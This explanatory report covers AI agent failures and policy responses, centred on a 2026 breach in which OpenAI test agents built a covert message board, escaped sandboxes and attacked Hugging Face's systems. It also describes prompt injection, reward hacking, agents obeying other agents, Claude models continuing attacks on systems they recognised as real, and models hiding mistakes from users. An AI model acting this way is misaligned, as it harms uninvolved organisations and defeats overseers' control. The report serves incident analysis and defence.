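# Regulation, security patches or formal standards: the proposed paths for AI agents after a large breach

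## AI agents, how they fail, and the three proposed responses

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to software tools and accounts so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine transactions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Policymakers, developers and researchers have proposed three responses to such failures: fixing each flaw as it appears, placing legal requirements on developers, and holding agents to formal standards of behaviour.

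### How an agent works

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. The brief provisionally describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies the parts in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them.

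The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a procurement agent that approves a firm's purchases and corresponds with its suppliers. Suppose a supplier emails this agent an invoice for forty laptops. The scaffolding software, or harness, first assembles a block of text for the model, containing the firm's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any notes saved from earlier work, and the email. The model responds with text, in this case a request to look up the supplier's contract. The model cannot open the contract itself, so the harness runs the search and adds the result to the block. The model then processes the longer block and produces its next request, perhaps to approve the payment, and after that one to write to the supplier. This loop continues until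 the model reports that the work is complete or a person stops it.

Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey of one open-source agent program, that some agents alternate between reasoning and acting, as described above, while others plan the whole task before starting it. Many keep a long-term memory of preferences and past work, so a false entry can keep affecting an agent's decisions long after the task that produced it. Some create other agents and give them parts of the job.

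A tool can be anything the harness can run for the model, such as a search engine, a web browser, a payment system or a command line that executes code. Most tools that matter also need a credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that proves to another computer system who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. When the procurement agent approves a payment, the finance system checks the credential but has no access to the reasoning behind the request. The damage an agent can do therefore depends heavily on the credentials it holds and any others it comes across while working.

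Developers can test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions while limiting the code it may run and the effects it may have elsewhere. OpenAI also switches off internet access for some tasks. Isolation can be partial, however, because an agent that has to install software needs a connection to a server that holds the software, and that connection is a possible way out.

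### Three kinds of failure

The procurement agent could send money to the wrong account for three quite different reasons, though the loss would look the same in the firm's books.

An outsider may have hijacked the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the agent that manages the inbox collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker. This is possible because the firm's orders and a stranger's email sit side by side in the block of text described above. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a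 CV to approve it for interview. David C points out that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. It has no built-in boundary between an instruction and the material the instruction is about.

Hijackers can also get in through the add-ons that agents load. These are often called "skills", and they are packages of instructions and scripts that users download from public marketplaces. *Technical Report* (2026) examined 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, some of which stole credentials or installed a backdoor. The procurement agent described by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is compromised in this type of attack. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's wide access to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs attribute these actions to the trusted agent, which delays discovery.

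The outsider may instead be the agent's own user, an attacker whose instructions the agent follows. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a criminal who had breached a software provider extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customer organisations, then copied more than 2,100 sign-in tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Across the operations, people still chose the targets and looked over what the agents had stolen. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they give little idea of how common such attacks are.

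Finally, the agent may have exceeded its task with no hostile party involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which switches off security updates because they require a restart. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a real case from February 2026, in which an agent wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The July breach was also a failure of this kind, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

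US agencies now have official terms for such events. In October 2026 NIST joined the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cyber-security agency, in issuing voluntary practices for firms that train or test agents, and the lawyer Frances Green sets out their definitions in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A control incident is a significant action by an agent, instructed neither by its operator nor by an attacker, that breaks the limits set on its task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. (The agencies write "SI control incident"; SI stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI in general.)

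Under these definitions, a hijacked agent does not cause a control incident, because the attacker's planted text counts as an instruction. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga calls this a blind spot for companies that may become victims. The objection has some force, since a company whose data was stolen will care little whether the agent was following someone's instructions. But investigators who want to know why an agent misbehaved without being instructed to have good reason to exclude hijacks.

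NIST has categorized these problems in more than one way. Its January request covered attacks on agents, models with deliberately planted flaws, and sound models that misbehave anyway, but excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks. In slides from May, NIST staff proposed two categories, one for attacks on AI and the other for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second category includes both agents used by criminals and agents that overreach. NIST is considering the same division for its incident-response guide, with one part on attacks on AI systems and a possible second part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

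The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. A filter that spots hostile instructions in incoming email may prevent a hijack, but it has nothing to detect when the attacker is the user or when the agent leaves its task unprompted. Closing abusive customers' accounts works against criminals who rent an agent from a vigilant company, but it doesn't address problems that arise in a developer's own tests or stop someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a private machine.

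Narrow permissions protect against more kinds of failure. If the procurement agent's credential allows payments only to approved suppliers, the agent can't use it to pay a stranger, whether it was misled by a planted email or made a bad decision on its own. The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests that defences against hijacking may help with accidental harm. But a criminal who operates an agent decides what to connect it to, so the limits have to come from the model's developer or the target's defences.

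Some events don't fit neatly into any of these categories. OpenAI found that during the July breach, its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. This resembles prompt injection without an outsider, so a remedy aimed only at outsiders would not address it.

### Three responses

Under incremental patching, the firms that build and run agents repair specific flaws in code, permissions, monitoring or model training while development continues. They act after something has gone wrong, or after a tester has shown that it could. No dedicated rule requires these repairs, so the pressure to make them comes from customers, reputation, ordinary liability and losses from the last failure. After the July breach, OpenAI began building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning. It also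 delayed some training runs, so patching does not rule out a voluntary pause.

Binding regulation would put legislatures, regulators and courts in charge. Some legal duties apply before any harm, such as assessing risks before a system goes on sale, and others apply afterwards, such as reporting an incident or compensating its victims. Authorities would enforce these duties through fines, court orders and the power to keep a product off the market. The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive law of this type, but Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that it fits agents poorly, even though it covers them in principle. For example, it requires human overseers to be able to halt a high-risk system, but halting an agent may not undo orders it has already placed or money it has already moved.

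Under formal standards, experts would write down in advance what counts as good conduct, for the agent or for the firm that runs it. The standards apply before harm occurs, and in one version at the moment an agent tries to act. Who enforces them depends on which of two things "standard" means, and the debate often confuses the two.

### Two meanings of "formal standard"

A consensus standard is a document in which experts and firms set out what they agree is good practice, so that auditors can check whether a company follows it. The European standards body ETSI has published one with baseline security requirements for AI, and David C organizes advice on prompt injection around it. AIUC-1, a newer standard for agents, is still in early adoption, a researcher told Help Net Security for *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026). The field is too young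 for a controlled comparison of firms that use AIUC-1 with firms that do not.

Such documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though they can gain force in other ways. Green, in The National Law Review, expects the October federal practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a firm behaved reasonably, and their definitions to shape contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits.

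A formal behavioural specification states what an agent may and may not do, precisely enough that a program outside the model can check each proposed action and block any that break the rules. This is called runtime enforcement. One design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program, records where each piece of data came from, and applies security rules as the program runs. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL's protection as deterministic, unlike that of AI-based detectors, which only make a successful attack less likely.

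For the procurement agent, a consensus standard might require the firm to give each agent only the access its job needs and to review that access regularly. An auditor would check this by reading records and interviewing staff, perhaps once a year. A behavioural specification might forbid any payment to an account number that came from an email, and software would test every payment against that rule. The auditor can notice that nobody is responsible for the agent, or that the firm never wrote a sensible rule. The software would miss both problems, but it runs whenever a payment is made.

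Evidence about one meaning of "formal standards" does not carry over to the other. CaMeL's guarantees are no reason to think that yearly audits make firms safer. Complaints about slow committees apply to standards documents, but not to a rule that a firm writes for its own agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati note, for example, that the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI systems have been delayed to late 2026.

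### Which should lead

The three responses are compatible. European law already combines regulation with standards, since the AI Act states duties in general terms and harmonised technical standards spell out how a company can meet them. Patches can also inform standards. SC Media's *Defend AI together or fail alone* proposes that when several companies find the same weakness, a standard should require others to test for it. Companies may be reluctant to share what went wrong if admitting it exposes them to lawsuits, so the article suggests anonymous reporting.

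*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's January request widely thought that established cyber security principles were still relevant but needed adapting for agents. They wanted government to offer guidance, help firms share information and promote standards.

The federal practices of October draw on all three responses. They include repairing the flaws an agent exploited, restricting its network connections to an approved list, bringing in independent auditors, and meeting any legal duty to report. The dispute is over which response should lead, which could affect who decides whether a training run or test may start. The practices, as summarised in The National Law Review, advise organisations to assess the risks beforehand and start only when their leadership is satisfied. With patching, that judgement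 stays with the developer's own managers. A binding law could let a regulator overrule them. Standards could require an outside auditor's approval, or let the managers start and have software block particular actions once the agent is running.

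## The July 2026 breach and the incidents disclosed after it

In the weeks before the July breach, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a security alert on 27 June and restarted testing on 7 July after an outage. OpenAI and Hugging Face have since published detailed accounts of what happened before and after those decisions.

### Early signs, May to July

The trouble began while OpenAI was training agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Many of the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal program that supplied software packages. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such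 notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used it to get onto the internet.

Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know the board existed, and OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the breach.

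On 26 June, agents working on a set of cyber-security tests gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a test in the same set and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out Artifactory. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the installation offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which the people in charge did not yet understand. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, regained access to the internet and started a new board. OpenAI had trained the model behind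 most of this activity during the weeks the first board was in use, which may be why its agents set up a new one so quickly.

### Inside Hugging Face's systems

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies to its public products.

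Two models were involved. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the incident with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

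On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems, which serve customers. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one worker, a unit that processes customers' datasets, to having administrator-level access to several clusters of computers. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

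Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dated between 9 and 13 July, according to the company summary quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The reconstruction may be incomplete because it relies on logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 11 July as the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, nearly twice as many as any other. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but the agents could replace failed attempts so quickly that enough attempts worked.

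The number of agents is easier to establish from OpenAI's side. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the full version of the outside investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Despite this access, the agents took little customer data. Hugging Face found that they opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. They also read some operational records of search queries. The company found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. The agents altered one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never entered a released product. According to a Hugging Face employee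 whom Forlini quotes, an agent sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the effect.

The agents were less careful with the data they did take, copying some private test data into public Hugging Face datasets, in one case after encrypting it. Their outside base was an application that a customer had hosted on Modal, a cloud company whose own platform was not compromised. OpenAI counted four accounts on four services that the agents had entered during the incident.

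### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with an AI system that sorts security signals, and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. The company had also reported the incident to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the malicious commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers.

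OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An alert on 19 July about a different set of events exposed the agents. After 13 July, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator control of a cluster, and a monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials.

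The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's models on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and called Hugging Face to warn it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own evidence contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days after the intrusion ended. It reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

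### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI's statement of 21 July gave the same explanation. The outside investigators later read the agents' written reasoning and reached a different conclusion.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the published paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' effort to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how a flag was obtained, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores.

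The investigators' conclusion is more convincing than Hugging Face's, which was drawn without access to the agents' reasoning. However, the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

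OpenAI named four patterns of behaviour that contributed. One was cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn a high score. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent used a weakness in the test setup to copy the original, and was rewarded for submitting the copy. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed their surroundings for such weaknesses increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

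Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that adds support for this explanation. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations partly based on the July breach, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Because another language model simulated the results of every action, the experiment shows that rewarded cheating can produce this kind of conduct, but not how much it contributed in July.

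OpenAI said another cause was that the agents persisted at impossible tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and had given some agents far more room to reason than its customers get.

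Unauthorised communication turned many separate attempts into a joint one. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the habit spread to agents that had no such tool. Once the board existed, some agents searched for credentials while others looked for flaws or coordinated the work, and each agent's discoveries were available to the rest. The investigators found that some agents deliberately ended their own runs to send back information about the scorer, even though they risked failing their tasks.

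The agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent noted in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover harm to Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Without the board, the first agent's hesitation might have stopped it.

Some agents refused to take part. One described what it saw on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and concluded that it should not join. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would amount to manipulating a real person. A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but this does not mean they all refused, because the board had hosted other cheating projects for days before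 the attack began.

### Incidents disclosed afterwards

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

These agents could reach the internet without escaping from their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment, had left the connection open. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real website. It broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model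 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped in this way, and cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

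In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developers intended. By 31 August it also cited two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case involving Claude Mythos 5. It said the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 cyber-security test runs. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so the misconduct lay entirely in how it used that access. Meta later said that its AI systems had misbehaved too, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Google has also disclosed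 incidents.

OpenAI has published the longest list of incidents. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* summarises six reports that the company released in September under a new disclosure framework. In these cases, models hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, and used websites to pass information to one another. None of these cases resembles a break-in, though several of the behaviours also appeared in the July breach.

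In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, all from June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that OpenAI rated two of them critical. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report that draws on Forlini's, describes all four. In one of the critical cases, an agent whose task called for public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators. In the other, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. A third agent made a purchase with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, reasoning that the money was probably abandoned. The fourth connected to the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and kept developing its method after the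 task was over.

The hospital case is also relevant to OpenAI's account of cheating. Another AI model scored the agent's answers and marked some correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained the data. If such scores are used in training, they can make the behaviour more likely.

In June, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and it had discovered or published many of them only months later.

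### What the counts leave out

A combined total of these disclosures would mean little because the organisations counted different things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. They include agents that broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Faking a test result and entering a stranger's database may have the same cause, but they pose quite different risks to the public.

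The July breach fits the federal definition of a control incident, but Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. The models had instructions to break into a target, and those instructions set no limits on where they could look for the flag. A strict reader could conclude that the models broke no limit, even though they attacked companies nobody had asked them to attack.

Firms also decide what to publish. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to Global News, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company has acknowledged some cases only after outsiders made them public, including an intrusion involving RubyGems, a software package service. OpenAI warns that its reports do not cover every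 known case or show how often such behaviour occurs.

The number of incidents a firm finds depends partly on how hard it searches. Anthropic discovered its three incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A developer with no incidents on record may have safer agents, or it may not have looked. OpenAI's cases may be concentrated in May and June because of the models in use at the time, or because investigators examined that period most closely.

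Public databases repeat these gaps and can add their own errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes an entry on Anthropic's cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry's AI-written summary attributes the cases to misconfigured test environments. The entry is dated 1 September, a day after Anthropic added the two alignment problems to its explanation. Someone who relied on the summary would conclude that closing the network connection had solved the problem.

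Only two of the published figures have a denominator. Anthropic reported six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and the UK institute reported 10 in 122, or about one in 12. The roughly two-thousandfold difference does not measure how much more dangerous one group of models is than the other, since Mythos 5 appears in both. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, many of which presumably gave it no reason to try, whereas the institute's testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

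Neither rate applies directly to the agents that companies and consumers use, because the models in both sets of tests ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found after the breach that its model's rate of attempts to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the company added the instructions and control software from its commercial products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they cover only one test, so the reduction may be larger or smaller for agents doing ordinary work.

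## The case for patching

Supporters of patching see the July breach as a series of specific mistakes that people could have found and corrected. The earliest dates from 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. The task depended on files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, so it tried to get out through Artifactory. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Tony Anscombe of the security firm ESET blames people for the whole affair, because someone forgot to supply a file the agents needed and nobody fully defined which methods they could use.

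Later mistakes were just as concrete, and each has a fairly clear repair. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential. When an agent submitted a forged administrator token, Artifactory returned a genuine one. An agent also uploaded a dataset that directed Hugging Face's servers to the wrong file, which caused them to reveal their own secrets. OpenAI reported the token flaw on 6 July to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, and the two later checked the patches together.

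### Why start with repairs

The developer holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. With only its own logs, Hugging Face could not identify the attacking model and misjudged the agents' motive. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning and the training records, and searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could read the reasoning only because OpenAI gave them access. A regulator without that access would know about as much as Hugging Face did.

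Developers can also act quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used as message boards, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running that day, and within six weeks it had published a full plan of repairs. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were still not available five years later. Quick repairs do not guarantee success, though. OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, but agents had found another way out by 8 July.

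Supporters of patching also point to earlier experience with fuzzing, an automated way to find bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it fail. Attackers and defenders could both use it, but software makers could run it on their own code before release and repair what they found. Supporters expect AI agents to give defenders the same advantage.

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. OpenAI's agents, while testing the company's defences, found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version.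 They have since released one, which protects people who have nothing to do with OpenAI. These results show that agents find real flaws and that firms can repair them in bulk. Neither company can say how many flaws remain, and the figure of 18,000 does not show how many of the issues an attacker could have used.

Several security organisations favour specific repairs of this kind. Rapid7, a security firm, treats package servers and testing software as part of the security boundary when they stand between a capable agent and the internet. It recommends narrower credentials, separated networks and fast containment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises firms to monitor whole sequences of actions, because installing a package, looking up a credential and contacting an outside server each look ordinary on their own. It also advises them to set up a model on their own computers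 for investigating attacks before one happens, since Hugging Face had to do this during the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, also sought technical remedies. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

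The laboratories' argument is partly about who controls the risk. OpenAI's researchers told the Black Hat security conference in August that automated defence must catch up with automated attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory and objects that Amodei does not explain why safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would notice if it were not.

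In the same essay, Amodei also calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and rejects self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The strongest case for patching is therefore that repairs should come first, because the people who can make them already know what broke, and that laws can follow once there is more experience to draw on.

### OpenAI's repairs, layer by layer

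OpenAI designed its repairs on the assumption that agents will sometimes defeat a control. It therefore wants several independent controls for each purpose, so that an agent has to beat all of them.

The innermost layer is the isolation of workloads, the individual jobs on OpenAI's research computers. On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their test containers and took full control of the virtual machines that hosted them. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, which share less with the host computer than containers do. It has removed Artifactory from this environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also cut back standing privileges, the permissions that an account holds even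 when it isn't using them.

Network limits come next, because in July the agents got out through services that had internet access. OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic to a list of approved destinations and enforcing the limit both at the sandbox and across the whole cluster of computers. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, even through another service, except through a controlled store of saved web content that some tasks need. OpenAI is also trying to stop workloads from changing their own network limits, because on 19 July agents created network components that potentially exposed part of its internal systems to the internet.

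A third layer monitors what the model does and writes. Before the breach, OpenAI was already checking the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not turned the monitors on for the tests in question. They now cover all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the next model, they also cover internal use with tools. In the two-stage system that Help Net Security describes, small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running monitored models.

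The fourth layer, training, is meant to make agents less likely to test the other three. Because earlier training had rewarded some cheating, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that score the method as well as the answer, and that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their permissions even when they find an exposed password or another agent tries to persuade them otherwise. In August OpenAI described much of this as work in progress. It is harder to check that the training holds up in unfamiliar situations than to check that a network connection is closed.

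The last layer is a set of escalation rules for staff. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern, and the most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the on-call staff confirmed the alert and still let the run continue. Under the new rule, confirming the alert would have been a reason to stop if OpenAI had classed it as severe. In August the company was still writing the criteria for severity.

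The two half-hours total about an hour, and the agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so responders who kept to the timetable could have interrupted the spread. The timetable still depends on people answering their pagers, so OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody responds. The company eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

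### Two numbers from OpenAI

OpenAI offers two figures as evidence that these safeguards work, and both come from its own experiments on its own failure.

The first is the more than 100-fold drop in attempts to compromise outside infrastructure when the model ran with the instructions and control software of a commercial product. OpenAI built a new test that measures how often a model attacks systems beyond its task while working on ExploitGym. It then compared the product setup with the sparser instructions that it normally gives research models. OpenAI's August post states that the rate "can drop over 100x", which may not be the typical result. The post credits ChatGPT's setup, while the technical report credits ChatGPT's setup in one passage and the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Readers therefore cannot tell exactly which safeguards produced the drop.

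A large reduction in attempts can also leave a real danger. Suppose safeguards cut the share of agents that try to break into an outside system from one in ten to one in a thousand. If OpenAI ran each of the 898 tasks ten times, about nine agents would still try. In July a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and gave them to all the others, so a few attempts may be enough for a breach if the agents can communicate.

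The figure is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that the same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions and software. OpenAI had left off protections it already had, and adding them costs little compared with training a new model. It had a reason to turn some of them off, since the commercial filters would have flagged the hacking tasks themselves. But a tester could presumably tell a model to stay within bounds without stopping it from attacking the intended target.

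OpenAI states that its August monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing is plausible. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, so an alarm did not have to be immediate to be useful.

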